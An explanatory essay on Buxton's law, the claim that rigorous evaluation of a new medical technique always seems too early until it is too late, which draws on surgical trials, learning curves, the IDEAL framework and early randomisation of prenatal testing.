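# Buxton's law: when to evaluate a new medical technique or an AI system

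## What Martin Buxton said about heart transplants

Buxton's law is that rigorous evaluation of a new technique always seems too early until it is suddenly too late. Martin Buxton, a health economist at Brunel University, made the remark in 1987 after several years of studying British heart transplants. It appeared in his chapter on that work in a volume edited by his fellow economist Michael Drummond. Buxton worked in health technology assessment, which studies a treatment's effects, costs and wider consequences to inform decisions on its use. Researchers in the field still quote him when they argue about when to do a study. People now have the same argument about artificial intelligence, where developers keep changing a system while others are already using it.

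Later papers quote his words differently. Two surgeons, Blencowe and Blazeby, in *Beyond Buxton*, give them as "it's always too early [to evaluate] until suddenly, unfortunately, it's too late". Cook (2009), in *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials*, has "always too early [for rigorous evaluation]" and drops "unfortunately"; he cites a review of learning curves, not the 1987 chapter. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* leaves out any mention of evaluation and calls the remark a paradox. *NICE's early value assessment*, a recent commentary, includes "for rigorous evaluation" in the quotation without brackets. The brackets in the older versions suggest that someone quoting him added "rigorous". The word matters because the dispute is over when to run a proper comparison, and hardly anyone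 thinks it is too early to record how the first patients fare.

### The study at Papworth and Harefield

At the end of October 1981 the Department of Health and Social Security, then the ministry in charge of the National Health Service (NHS), funded researchers at Brunel and Cambridge for three years to study the heart transplant programmes at Papworth and Harefield hospitals. They had to find out what the programmes cost inside the hospitals, what they cost the rest of the NHS and other public bodies, and what patients gained. Buxton described the study's design while the work was still under way, in a paper in *Measuring the Social Benefits of Medicine* (Teeling Smith, 1983).

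Surgeons at both hospitals were already transplanting hearts, and nobody had set up the programmes as an experiment. Buxton himself said the ideal would have been a randomised trial. Such a trial would have taken patients whom the surgeons would accept for a transplant and assigned them by chance either to receive one or to stay on medical treatment, so that the two groups differed only by chance and by the treatment they received.

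Without that, he had to look for comparisons among the patients who passed through the two hospitals. The team could not observe heart patients whose doctors never referred them, and most of those the surgeons assessed and turned down were too unlike the ones they accepted. The closest match, people rejected on purely psychosocial grounds or because they fell just outside the age limits, would have been a very small group. That left the accepted patients who were still waiting for a donor heart, but comparing them with transplant recipients could also mislead. Patients who died on the list may have been sicker than the rest, and those still waiting at any given moment may have been healthier patients whom the surgeons had not put at the top. Everyone who received a heart had survived until one turned up, which makes the operation look more effective than it was, but the surgeons may then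 have chosen the sickest of those left, which makes it look less effective. Buxton did not claim to know which bias was larger, and he asked for "extreme caution" with every comparison.

The researchers were also short of time. When they wrote their protocol, Papworth had money for transplants only until the end of December 1982 and Harefield only until the end of March 1983, so the transplants could have stopped about halfway through a three-year study. Each centre expected only 15 to 20 transplants a year. The team wanted to measure how well patients lived as well as how long, and each month spent designing a questionnaire would have meant missing patients they could not interview later. So they looked for an existing questionnaire that patients could answer by post, before and after the operation, and that other researchers were using on other kinds of patient.

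The report, by Buxton and Professor Roy Acheson, came out in April 1985. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, the government allocated £1.6 million to the two programmes for 1985–86. The Secretary of State then asked an advisory group how the NHS could best develop heart transplantation, and by January 1986 he had its answer and was about to announce his decisions. So the study reached ministers before they settled the future of the service. But it could not give them a reliable figure for the years of life that a transplant added, because of how the programmes had begun before the researchers arrived.

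### How Buxton saw the problem himself

Economists soon treated the study as a lesson in method. Drummond and Hutton (1985), surveying economic appraisals of health technology for a workshop, called it the most appropriate British example of a major case study but left Buxton to discuss it, since he had a paper on the programme. Buxton returned to the study in a talk at a London conference in 1997, which was published as a chapter in *Surgical Research and Development in the NHS* (Johnston and Sussex, 2000).

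Buxton began by asking how research on surgery differs from comparing "Pill A with Pill B". It is hard to tell when a variation on an old operation has become a new one. Surgeons learn by operating, which makes it harder to decide when to evaluate an operation and who should pay for the learning. Randomised trials are harder to run for surgery than for drugs. Surgeons, hospitals, insurers and manufacturers also have different reasons to innovate, evaluate and adopt.

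Buxton had met the learning problem in the evaluation of heart transplants. Critics of its timing often argued that a technique will never become cost-effective unless somebody is learning and developing it, so an economist who measures it during that period will measure it at its worst. Buxton accepted much of this, agreeing that somebody has to do the learning and that it needs money. He also pointed out that the whole team had to learn, including the nurses, who had to find out how to look after a transplant patient. But he did not want research funds to keep going to people who were simply "doing" the operation while claiming still to be learning it. He proposed two separate budgets, each with its own test. Development work would be funded for what it teaches that will help future patients, and a routine service for what it achieves for present patients at its price.

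That separation is sensible, but it leaves open who decides that the learning is over. The surgeons doing the operation are best placed to judge, but under Buxton's scheme they would lose their research money if they said it was over.

### The same problem in a hernia repair

Heart transplants are rare and dramatic, so the terms are easier to follow with groin hernia repair as the example. Suppose nearly every surgeon in a country repairs hernias through one open cut, and a few start using keyhole surgery with a camera.

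A randomised trial is fair to patients while there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty, in one clinician or in the profession, about which of two treatments is better. Cook notes that a profession may be undecided even when most of its individual members have strong preferences. Buxton, speaking as a potential patient, admitted that he did not want "too much equipoise" in the surgeon operating on him.

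The keyhole surgeons will also be clumsy at first. Results improve as a user or team gains experience with a technique (the learning curve), so a trial in the opening months compares beginners with surgeons experienced in the older operation. To avoid this, one trial of hernia repair that Cook describes admitted only surgeons who had done ten keyhole repairs and then shown their competence in five more under supervision.

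While the organisers wait for surgeons to qualify, the technique continues to spread from its inventors to general use, a process called diffusion, and patients hear about it. Buxton imagined a patient whose doctor explains that nobody knows which of two operations is better in the long run. The patient does know that he will be walking normally a week after the minimally invasive operation, while the traditional one means three weeks of recuperation and three months off work. He reasonably chooses the minimally invasive operation for its faster recovery, so he doesn't join the trial.

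Some years later, hospitals have paid for the cameras, trainees have had little practice with the open repair, and patients expect keyhole surgery. The technique is now entrenched, meaning that skills, money, habits and expectations make it hard to withdraw or to withhold from a comparison group. A technique can become entrenched whether or not it is better than the old one. Researchers ran their trial of keyhole hernia repair before it became entrenched.

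### Why operations spread without a trial

A new drug cannot easily follow that path. Mowatt, Bower and colleagues (1997), in *When and how to assess fast-changing technologies*, set out the usual stages. Researchers first give the drug to people, usually healthy volunteers with no comparison group, and then run a second round of tests. Once it looks reasonably effective, they compare it at full scale with the current standard treatment, often in a randomised trial. They continue to follow its use after it goes on sale. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require randomised evidence before the company may sell the drug, so it hardly spreads while the trial runs and doctors have little chance to grow attached to it.

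Operations face no equivalent barrier. A surgeon who thinks of a better way to join two pieces of bowel can generally try it on the next suitable patient, describe it at a meeting and teach it to colleagues. *Continuity of outcome assessment throughout the lifecycle of surgical research* reports that new procedures and devices can enter use outside formal research, and that early studies of them are rare and often small and uncontrolled. Part of the problem is that a new treatment may have no identifiable starting date. A pill has a fixed composition, and changing it makes a different pill. But surgeons vary in how they do even a traditional operation, and a series of small changes can add up to a new procedure without anyone having decided to introduce one.

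There is also little financial incentive to run a trial. Operations usually aren't patented, so no company can expect to recover the cost. Many instruments and implants are patented, but their makers face lower barriers than drug companies do. John Wallwork, a transplant surgeon at Papworth who spoke at the same conference as Buxton, had seen firms lose interest in a trial once they had marketing approval. Buxton drew up a table of each group's incentives. Surgeons and manufacturers had an incentive to innovate, hospitals and manufacturers had an incentive to adopt, and only the bodies that pay the bills had a clear incentive to evaluate. He marked the incentive to evaluate as negative for private surgeons and private hospitals. He called the table purely impressionistic and said there was little good evidence behind it, so it is best read as his informed opinion.

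Professional habit matters too. *Surgical innovation, statistical analysis, and professional culture* describes the history of one operation, in which some surgeons expected the value of a new technique to be obvious and others held that results depend on hundreds of small details that no trial could capture. The second objection has some force, but it is more a reason to design trials differently than to go without them.

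Cook cites audits in which about half of the treatments used in internal medicine rested on randomised trials, against a quarter or less in two audits of surgery. These figures are old, and some operations, such as stitching a torn artery, hardly need a trial. But surgeons have also adopted unnecessary operations. They used to treat the chest pain of angina by tying off an artery inside the chest wall, and the procedure was popular until two small randomised trials, some 20 years after it was proposed, found it no better than a sham. Buxton described one of these trials, published in 1959, in which all 17 patients had the same incision but the surgeon tied the artery in only some of them. Both groups improved equally.

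### Two claims in one sentence

Buxton's gloomy conclusion depends on two claims that could be true separately: people never accept an early moment as the right time to evaluate, and then it suddenly becomes too late. If only the first were true, evaluation would keep being postponed but would remain possible. A careful planner could deal with the second alone by setting a date well in advance.

Wallwork gave the example of stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open, which always seemed too early to evaluate. When cardiologists began using them, a better stent was always due the next year, so each decision to postpone the trial was reasonable on its own.

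The abruptness has a fairly simple explanation. Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*, describe broad agreement among writers on surgical trials that the earliest time for a trial is when the procedure stops changing, and the latest is when adoption becomes exponential and recruitment fails. Exponential growth looks slow for a long time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of surgeons use an operation and the share doubles every year. It is 8% after two years, when a cautious committee might still call the technique experimental, and 64% after five. Wallwork complained that a trial could take one, two or three years just to set up. If the committee acted at 8% and took three years, most surgeons would already have chosen the operation by the time the trial opened.

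It can even be too early and too late to evaluate a technique at the same time. Wallwork's group tried for years to organise a randomised trial of a pump that helps a failing heart, in patients unsuitable for a transplant. Each pump cost about £40,000. The NHS would not buy them because they were still in development, and the manufacturer would not supply them because it was already selling them around the world, so the trial never started.

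None of this makes the remark a law in the scientific sense. Buxton was generalising from experience, and the authors who quote him use the sentence as a neat statement of a dilemma without testing it. A test would need a list of new techniques drawn up before anyone knew their fate, with the dates on which people declined to evaluate each one and the date, if any, on which a trial became impossible. The cases that come to mind are mostly the missed ones, which people notice afterwards. Taken literally, "always" is also false, since Cook mentions a surgical trial in which randomisation began with the first handful of patients. When Blazeby (2016) gave a conference talk on evolving surgical techniques, she put the matter as a question in her title: *Is Buxton's Law still true?*

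## The case for waiting until a technique has settled

People who call a trial premature are often right that it would measure the wrong thing. If surgeons are still learning and altering an operation, a trial measures how beginners did with an early version, while most later patients will have a more practised surgeon and a different version. This argument is older than Buxton's remark. When Mowatt and colleagues searched the literature for the NHS, they found no paper mainly about when to assess a technique, but several writers had argued for waiting in papers on other subjects.

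### Growing skill and outdated results

In 1975, Love objected to treating operations like drugs, because an operation depends on manual skill. Its details change as surgeons gain experience, and skill varies between surgeons and over time in the same surgeon. He concluded that nobody can judge an operation's safety or effectiveness until surgeons perform it properly.

Gelijns (1990), who compared how drugs, devices and procedures are developed, made the same point about risk. A procedure's risks and benefits may change considerably while practitioners are still gaining skill, so an early estimate of either may soon be wrong. She still wanted the early period recorded, so she proposed careful non-randomised studies of the first patients, followed by randomised or similarly well-controlled trials at selected institutions. Bunker and colleagues had argued for much the same order in 1978 because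 later trials would have more experienced surgeons and more patients. But they had also looked at four new operations and found that surgeons had performed three of them a great many times before a randomised trial took place. They thought earlier trials would have settled matters sooner.

Fineberg (1985) warned that a trial's results may describe a version of a technology that doctors no longer use, because a new technology changes fastest just after its introduction, which is also when people most want it assessed. He added that a technology's value depends on the alternatives, which change too. Doctors also get better at using a machine even if nobody alters it, and the diseases it treats may shift in the population.

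This last argument has a weakness. Alternatives and diseases never stop changing, so if change were reason enough to wait, the wait would never end. Gelijns and Rosenberg (1994) observed that adoption often starts a long period of redesign, as users report back to the makers. Fineberg's list is a better argument for repeating an assessment than for delaying the first one. Most of the writers whom Mowatt and colleagues reviewed wanted assessment to start early and continue. The argument from skill is stronger, because a learning curve does flatten out.

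In a review of surgical innovation in North America, *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, Roberts, Zygun and colleagues (2019) add that an early trial can do harm as well as mislead. Its organisers have to define the operation and hold surgeons to that definition, which may stop the surgeons from improving it. Surgeons may also make several small changes that together help patients, even though the benefit of each is too small for a trial to detect.

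### One operation, two results

To illustrate the learning curve with invented figures, suppose a surgeon's complication rate with a new operation is 20% in the first 20 cases and 8% afterwards. The old operation, which everyone already does well, has a rate of 12%.

If each surgeon in a trial does 30 of the new operations, the first 20 produce 4 complications and the last 10 produce 0.8 on average. The complication rate is 16%, so the new operation looks worse than the old one, which has a rate of 12%. If the same surgeons each do 100, the first 20 again produce 4 complications and the other 80 produce 6.4. The rate is now 10.4%, so the new operation looks better. The two operations have equal rates at 60 cases per surgeon. Anyone who acted on the 30-case trial would abandon an operation that, in practiced hands, causes four fewer complications per hundred patients.

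The argument for waiting is most persuasive here, but it assumes that we already know the 8% figure, which nobody knows while the trial is running. If surgeons instead improve only to 13%, the new operation never becomes as safe as the old one.

| New operations per surgeon | Average rate if surgeons improve to 8% | Average rate if surgeons improve to 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16.0% | 17.7% |
| 60 | 12.0% | 15.3% |
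| 100 | 10.4% | 14.4% |
| 300 | 8.8% | 13.5% |

When each surgeon has done 30 cases, the good operation and the bad one look almost alike, and an enthusiast for either could say that the results will improve with practice. It is therefore unjustified to reject the operation because of the short trial or to adopt it because of the enthusiast's promise.

Real learning curves are smoother than this one. Corrigan and colleagues report that writers on surgical trials usually describe them by a starting level, a rate of learning and a final plateau. They show that the same curve can make a new operation look better than the old one, worse, or no different, depending only on how experienced the participating surgeons are. Some trial organisers have responded by admitting only surgeons who have finished learning, as the hernia trial tried to do by requiring qualifying cases. In the example, such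 a trial would find 8%, which is correct for experts but is a poor guide to a hospital's results when its own surgeons take up the operation. Others run a pragmatic trial, which admits the ordinary mix of surgeons, but that mix changes during the trial as the surgeons all gain experience.

Surgeons who wait until the new operation has settled still have to learn it. Each one causes 1.6 more complications over the first 20 cases than with the old operation, and needs another 40 cases at the better rate to make up for them. A surgeon who does ten a year would take six years to do all 60. Whether the operation is worth adopting therefore depends partly on how many cases each surgeon will do, and a trial limited to experts cannot show that.

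### McGregor's argument for wide use first

McGregor (1994) went further than the others, arguing that a technology has to spread fairly widely before anyone can assess it. Once someone has shown that it can work, many operators may need years of use to develop and refine it. Even when its efficacy in ideal conditions is proven, nobody can measure its effectiveness in ordinary practice until ordinary practitioners are using it.

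Waiting makes it easier to find enough experienced surgeons for a trial. To distinguish a complication rate of 8% from one of 12%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs about 880 patients in each group. The inventor of an operation and a few colleagues would take many years to treat that many. If 29 surgeons share the 880 new operations, each does about 30, and if they all start as beginners, the complication rate in the trial would be 16%. If nine surgeons share them, each does nearly 100, and the rate would be about 10.4%. The organisers therefore need either a few surgeons who do the operation constantly or many who have already practised it, and they can find many only if the operation has spread.

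Mowatt and colleagues objected that waiting would let ineffective or harmful technologies spread too, and that a trial becomes much harder to run once a technique is entrenched. McGregor conceded that technologies often spread further than assessment requires. The case for waiting therefore depends on being able to stop the spread at the right point, and by default nobody can do that for an operation.

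At least one professional society has held back a new technique while it was being evaluated. The American Society of Colon and Rectal Surgeons restrained the use of keyhole surgery for colon cancer in the United States for more than five years while researchers ran a large randomised trial. *No surgical innovation without evaluation* (McCulloch, Altman and colleagues, 2009) cites this as a model for other societies. It required a professional body willing to restrain its members and a trial already under way.

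### The IDEAL framework

The same paper turned the case for waiting into a schedule for evaluation. Its IDEAL framework divides the evaluation of surgical innovations into five stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. McCulloch and colleagues wrote it after a series of meetings of surgeons and research methodologists. They presented it partly as a description of how operations develop anyway, because they doubted that they could change surgeons' habits quickly and preferred to fit the research to those habits.

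In the Idea stage (stage 1), one surgeon or a very small group performs an operation in people for the first time, on fewer than ten carefully chosen patients, to find out whether it can be done at all. The surgeon should tell the hospital beforehand if there is time, and should report the case in a register open to all surgeons, whether it went well or badly. McCulloch and colleagues thought it more important to report failures than successes, because other surgeons will otherwise repeat them, and they suggested anonymous reports like those pilots file about safety incidents.

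In the Development stage (2a), a few surgeons perform the operation on a small group, rarely more than 30 patients, and change it as they go. They should publish a protocol before operating on the first patient, then report every case in order, describing each change and when they made it. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the results improved because the surgeons changed the operation or because they had practised.

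Exploration (stage 2b) begins once surgeons have worked out the main technical points. More surgeons in more hospitals perform the operation, on up to a few hundred patients, and the research is mostly about how they learn it and which patients it suits. The main tool is a shared database covering every patient who has the procedure. Surgeons can also run a small randomised trial to find out whether a large one is feasible.

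In the Assessment stage (stage 3), researchers fully compare the technique with the current treatment, using a randomised trial unless there is a good reason not to. Some advances are too large for chance or bias to explain. Surgeons accepted ether as an anaesthetic without a trial, for example. If a conventional trial is impossible, McCulloch and colleagues list substitutes, including tracker trials, in which researchers add new versions of a technique as they appear. In the Long-term study stage (stage 4), researchers use registries of the operation in routine use to detect rare or late harms and differences between hospitals.

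Under the framework, a randomised trial must wait until surgeons have worked out the technique and enough of them are skilled in it. The organisers must also know which patients the operation is for, and have data from the earlier stages to calculate how many to recruit and to decide what counts as doing the operation well. *Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation* (Hirst, Cook and colleagues, 2013) describes the early studies as preparation for a trial. McCulloch and colleagues warned of a "tipping point" once a good version and enough trained surgeons exist, after which the operation may spread without evidence. The conditions for a fair trial are therefore much the same as those that let the operation spread, so the organisers may not have long to run the trial before it does.

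Their table of stages labels the operation "evolving" up to the end of Exploration and "stable" from Assessment onwards. In the text, they require only that the operation has evolved enough to deserve a full evaluation, and they allow it to keep evolving afterwards. A later adaptation of the framework for low-cost innovation, *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation*, puts progress towards a "stable, optimized version" one stage earlier, in Development, and uses Exploration to reach agreement among clinicians. The difference affects when a trial can open, but neither version includes a test for whether an operation is stable.

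### Measuring stability in the operating theatre

Blencowe and Blazeby set out to provide a test of whether a technique is stable. A technique is stable once surgeons carry it out in much the same way from case to case and are no longer redesigning it. Two surgeons following the same protocol will still operate differently, and so will one surgeon on two different days, so a useful test has to specify how much variation is acceptable.

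Their method starts by breaking the operation into its components and steps. Researchers then watch surgeons perform it and record how each step varies and changes over time. They repeat this until variation in the parts that matter for patients' results stays within limits set in advance. The width of these limits depends on the planned trial. Finally, the surgeons agree that the settled version fairly represents what they do.

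*Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions* (Blencowe, King and colleagues, 2025) describes an older trial that compared a standard operation for stomach cancer with a more radical one. In the standard group, 53% of patients had more tissue removed than the protocol specified, and in the radical group 84% had less. The operations patients received were much more alike than the ones the organisers had planned to compare, so the trial had little chance of finding a difference.

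Blencowe and Blazeby developed their method alongside two British trials, ROMIO in cancer of the oesophagus (the gullet) and By-Band in severe obesity. ROMIO compared open removal of the oesophagus with a hybrid operation, in which the surgeon works through keyhole cuts in the abdomen but opens the chest as usual. Blencowe and colleagues divided the operations into seven components and chose five as essential: how the surgeon gets in, freeing the tissue in front of the oesophagus at the diaphragm, freeing the tissue behind it, removing lymph nodes in the abdomen, and removing lymph nodes in the chest. For each component the team agreed what was compulsory, optional, flexible or forbidden. Surgeons joining for the main trial had to send in two unedited videos of their work, and 30 of the 31 did. The surgeon filled in a form after each operation in the trial, and someone photographed the essential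 steps for other surgeons to judge.

Surgeons reported on the forms that they had cleared the lymph nodes around the left gastric artery, one of the stomach's main vessels, in over 99% of patients. But the judges who looked at the photographs rated that step complete in 43% of their assessments of open operations and 54% of their assessments of hybrid ones. Part of the gap comes from missing or poor pictures. Excluding the assessments in which the judges could see too little to decide raises the figures to about 67% and 74%. Blencowe and colleagues warn that the photographs may make the surgery look less complete than it was. Even so, surgeons' own reports are evidently a weak guide to whether they all perform an operation the same way, and a panel deciding whether the operation had settled would usually have little other evidence.

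The photographs were mixed evidence on whether surgeons did the newer operation as thoroughly as the older one. The judges rated most steps complete more often in hybrid operations, though they could also assess more of those pictures. However, they rated the clearing of lymph nodes complete less often in hybrid operations around both the hepatic artery (24% of assessments against 32%) and the splenic artery (19% against 23%), and they more often rated it as not done at all. The removed tissue differed little between the groups when examined in the laboratory. The median number of lymph nodes was 23 after hybrid surgery and 25 after open surgery, and the median length of oesophagus removed was 85 mm in both. This is some reassurance that the trial was fair, but it does not settle whether surgeons cleared the tissue around those two arteries equally well.

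But the checking was laborious. The team gave up filming open operations because no camera arrangement worked well enough, and obtained a complete set of photographs for only 44 of 294 patients. Reviewing one video took many hours, and the trial employed a full-time photographer throughout. Developing the checks was one of the pilot's main aims, according to its protocol, *The feasibility of a randomized controlled trial of esophagectomy for esophageal cancer*, but the work was still unfinished when the main trial began, so the measurements cannot have determined when ROMIO started. They showed how closely surgeons kept to a protocol during a trial, but did not show beforehand that the operation was ready for one.

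### What happened in the two trials

ROMIO's timing partly supports the case for waiting. Surgeons first reported minimally invasive removal of the oesophagus in the early 1990s, according to the review *Advances in the curative management of oesophageal cancer*. The ROMIO pilot recruited its first patients two decades later, in April 2013. By the time the main trial was running, surgeons in England and Wales were using minimally invasive techniques in about half of operations intended to cure oesophageal cancer, a share that had been steady since 2015.

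On Buxton's account that should have been too late, but the trial still randomised 606 of the 1,417 patients referred for surgery. *Laparoscopic or open abdominal surgery with thoracotomy for patients with oesophageal cancer* (Akhtar, Alkhaffaf and colleagues, 2024) reports that 195 of the others declined and 139 had a surgeon who was not taking part. Patients' ratings of their own physical function over the first three months differed between the groups by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily have been chance. About a third of each group had a lung infection within 30 days. The paper concludes that surgeons who prefer either operation need not change. A technique that half the profession uses may be a good subject for a trial, since the profession is divided even if each surgeon is sure. If the share had gone on climbing to 90%, the same wait would have left the trial without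 a comparison group.

ROMIO also departed from a simple rule of waiting by including a third operation that was less common and still changing. Surgeons did this operation through keyholes in both the abdomen and the chest. At two of the hospitals, the researchers randomised patients among all three operations and assigned 73 to the newer one. The trial's protocol, *Laparoscopically assisted versus open oesophagectomy for patients with oesophageal cancer*, describes this part as a study of the operation's safety and evolution. The researchers treated it as part of the Exploration stage of the IDEAL scheme, which permits small randomised studies before an operation is stable.

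The By-Band trial opened in January 2013 to compare two operations for obesity, a gastric bypass and an adjustable band around the top of the stomach. Meanwhile, UK surgeons took up sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach and leaves a narrow tube. About two and a half years after the trial opened, when the sleeve had become widely used, the organisers added it as a third group and renamed the trial By-Band-Sleeve. Rogers, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation of the By‐Band randomized clinical trial to By‐Band‐Sleeve*, explain the change as a way to keep the study relevant to practice. The final paper, *Roux-en-Y gastric bypass, adjustable gastric banding, or sleeve gastrectomy for severe obesity*, reports that 1,351 patients had been randomised at 12 hospitals by September 2019.

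In this trial the choice of operations changed, as Fineberg had predicted. The organisers could not have anticipated the sleeve by measuring the stability of the bypass and the band, however carefully. If they had waited until surgeons' preferences settled, they might have had a tidier design, but they would have recruited no patients in the meantime. They could adapt because the trial was already recruiting.

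### How often surgeons follow the framework

IDEAL has been available since 2009. The systematic review *Outcome selection, measurement and reporting for new surgical procedures and devices* found 1,207 records that cited at least one of the framework's key papers. Only 136 mentioned IDEAL in the title or abstract, and 48 of those were relevant studies or protocols. Their authors described 11 as Idea, 16 as Development, nine as Exploration, one as Assessment and nine as covering several stages.

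The near-absence of full trials has several possible explanations. Most of the 48 publications dated from 2017 and 2018, and some of the operations may not have been ready for a trial. The organisers of a randomised trial may see no need to cite a framework, since everyone recognises the design. Surgeons may also publish an early study with the IDEAL label and never go on to the trial it was supposed to prepare for. This last explanation would be the most damaging to the case for waiting, but the review does not show which is right, because it counted papers and did not track what happened to each operation.

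A later review, *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, covered 104 studies and found that the number citing IDEAL rose over time. Development was again the most common stage, with 41 studies. Most studies kept close to the recommended numbers of patients, surgeons and hospitals, but one "Idea" study had 37 patients when the framework recommends fewer than ten. Another labelled simulator work as stage 1, which is stage 0 in the framework, and so classified its later patients one stage too high. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of the difficulty of applying the framework to the problem of defining an innovative procedure.

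All of these studies come from people who had at least heard of IDEAL, so they probably make surgical research as a whole look better than it is. Roberts and colleagues cite a count in which randomised trials made up 8.5% of the papers in three surgical journals in 2000 and 10% in 2010. The trials that surgeons run often lack the preparation that would justify waiting for them. Blencowe and colleagues cite a review of 80 surgical trials in which 18% set any entry requirement for surgeons or hospitals, 29% tried to standardise the operations and 28% checked how surgeons performed them.

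### Knowing when a technique has settled

The most serious objection to waiting is that people can recognise stability only afterwards. A surgeon who has not changed an operation for six months may change it next week. Mowatt and colleagues found several writers who believed in a critical point for assessment, but none had described it well enough for anyone to spot it at the time. Banta and Andreasen (1990) maintained that an assessment done too early is forgotten and one done too late is largely worthless, but did not say how to identify the right time. Stocking (1988) came closest, proposing the period when leading clinicians are interested in a technique but not yet committed to it. Mowatt and colleagues then plotted the number of publications each year on six medical technologies, and found no point on the curves that could have served as a signal to begin.

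The start of the process can be just as hard to see. McCulloch and colleagues admit that the first two stages may be mostly over before a surgeon realises that an approach is new. They give the example of severe pancreatitis. In the 1980s many surgeons operated early to remove dead tissue, and over the following years they gradually came to operate later or not at all.

Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether a surgeon's learning curve has flattened. In the worked example, suppose a surgeon has done 20 cases and we watch the next 20 to see whether the complication rate has fallen from 20% to 8%. Even if the surgeon has not improved, there is about a one in five chance of two or fewer complications, which would look like success. It takes many more cases, or many surgeons, to be confident that the curve has flattened, and the operation spreads while those cases accumulate.

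Supporters of waiting can reply that surgeons' technique can be watched directly, as Blencowe and Blazeby do. Every case shows how the surgeon operates, while only a few produce a complication. I expect this to identify a settled technique sooner than outcomes can, but ROMIO suggests that few hospitals have the resources to do it for every new operation. McCulloch and colleagues also recommend keeping a running total of each surgeon's results, updated after every case. This takes fewer resources but is limited by the small numbers just described.

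A better reply is that a trial does not need perfect stability. ROMIO's protocol fixed a few essential steps and left others to the surgeon. Its organisers started with a pilot at two hospitals and, when recruitment went well, counted nearly all the pilot patients in the main trial, so they did not have to identify the right moment before starting. By-Band added a new operation halfway through. These designs keep the preparation, which is the valuable part of the argument for waiting, without requiring anyone to announce when the technique has settled.

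Corrigan and colleagues would go further. They want trials designed to estimate the difference between two operations at each level of the surgeon's experience. In the example, such a trial would show that the new operation is worse for a surgeon's first 20 patients and better after that, and a hospital could then restrict it to experienced surgeons or supervise beginners. The estimates would stay valid as the profession learned. They acknowledge that no such designs exist yet and that experts and beginners may treat different kinds of patients. But if these designs can be made to work, a trial would not have to wait until surgeons had finished learning the operation.

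None of these replies helps the patients whom surgeons treat before randomisation begins. In the example, they face a 20% risk when the standard operation carries 12%. Because they were not randomly assigned, their results are also weak evidence about which operation is better. Chalmers argued in 1975 that this was unethical and that randomisation should begin with the first patient.

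## The case for randomising from the first patients

Thomas Chalmers, an American physician, spent years testing accepted treatments. In 1951 he began a randomised trial among soldiers with hepatitis in the Korean War, and it found no evidence that the long bed rest their doctors prescribed helped them recover. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *When should randomisation begin?*, Chalmers (1968) first proposed randomising from the moment a new treatment comes into use. He set out the full argument in 1975 and kept to it. Dickersin and Chalmers (2014), in *Thomas C Chalmers (1917-1995)*, report that when he had advanced prostate cancer he insisted on being treated within a randomised trial.

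### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (1981), in *The Clinical Trial*, points out that a doctor who tries a treatment and watches whether the patient improves is already doing research, but without a comparison group. On this view, a surgeon who performs a new operation on a series of patients is experimenting on them, even if nobody calls it a trial.

The first patients are ill, and usually a standard treatment exists. In an uncontrolled series they forgo that treatment for an operation that its inventor considers too undeveloped to compare with the standard one. Doctors eventually abandon many new treatments, so these patients may well be worse off. If the surgeon randomises instead, each patient has an even chance of receiving whichever treatment turns out to be better.

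Chalmers then asked what the surgeon could honestly tell a patient. Most investigators put off randomising because they fear the new treatment is not yet good enough to do well against the old one. He thought no patient would volunteer after reading a consent form that admitted this in the detail expected of a randomised trial.

Finally, as Mowatt and colleagues summarise the 1975 paper, a physician who is consciously enthusiastic about one treatment can never undertake a controlled trial of it. A surgeon who modifies an operation over a long series of patients is likely to become enthusiastic about it and so lose the equipoise that a later trial would need.

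One objection is that a beginner's first patients may do worse than they would with the old operation, as in the learning-curve example, and if everyone expects that, there is no equipoise. But this is a stronger objection to operating outside a trial, where every patient gets the beginner's operation, than to randomising, where only half do.

However, randomising spares fewer patients than it seems to. If each surgeon needs 20 cases to learn a new operation, giving half the patients the old one doubles the time surgeons take to learn, but just as many patients are operated on by a beginner. Randomising mainly helps when the new operation proves to be no good and surgeons drop it, because fewer people have had it by then.

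Chalmers also saw that the chance does not stay even during a trial. Strictly, it stops being even once the first pair of patients has been compared. If one treatment is ahead and one or two more results would settle the matter, a patient who knew this would refuse to be randomised. Chalmers had no full solution, but proposed telling patients about the problem in advance and having a committee that does not treat them decide when to stop the trial.

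### How early is early enough

Bunker and colleagues agreed only in part with the case for randomising from the first patients. Their 1978 review of four operations (shunts for high pressure in the vein to the liver, coronary bypass, intestinal bypass and hip replacement) found that trials of new operations came late. Surgeons had not collected results systematically before the trials, and a procedure that varies between hospitals and over time can produce conflicting evidence about benefits that once seemed clear. But Bunker and colleagues still wanted a feasibility study before randomising, reviewed by a central authority with the power and money to start a trial at several hospitals.

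Mowatt and colleagues came closer to Chalmers's view, recommending in 1997 that trials be "randomised from the outset". They accepted that the result might be less useful if the procedure later changed, but clinicians may no longer be willing to randomise once the procedure has visibly settled.

### A prenatal test that researchers randomised early

Chorionic villus sampling is a test for genetic disorders that uses a few cells from the developing placenta. The established test, amniocentesis, uses fluid from around the foetus at about 16 weeks of pregnancy, and the result can take another two to four weeks. The newer test is possible from about nine weeks, with a result roughly two weeks later, so a woman who decides to end the pregnancy can do so earlier and more safely. The main worry was that the sampling might cause miscarriages. Most foetuses tested are healthy and gain nothing from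 the test, so even a small extra risk matters.

Mowatt and colleagues reviewed how the technique was evaluated. The first papers on it in Medline date from 1983, and Canadian researchers were randomising women by 1984. Three more large studies followed within about a year.

| Study | Women | Comparison with amniocentesis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1984–89 | 2,787 randomised | Sampling through the cervix | 0.5 percentage points more losses, which could be chance |
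| Medical Research Council, Europe, 1985–89 | 3,248 randomised | Sampling by the obstetrician's preferred route | 4.6 points fewer successful pregnancies |
| Denmark, 1985–90 | 4,199 randomised | Sampling through the cervix or through the abdomen | Losses in low-risk women: 11.6% cervix, 6.3% abdomen, 7.0% amniocentesis |
| United States, 1985–86 | 2,278 and 671, not randomised | Sampling through the cervix | 0.8 points more losses, which could be chance |

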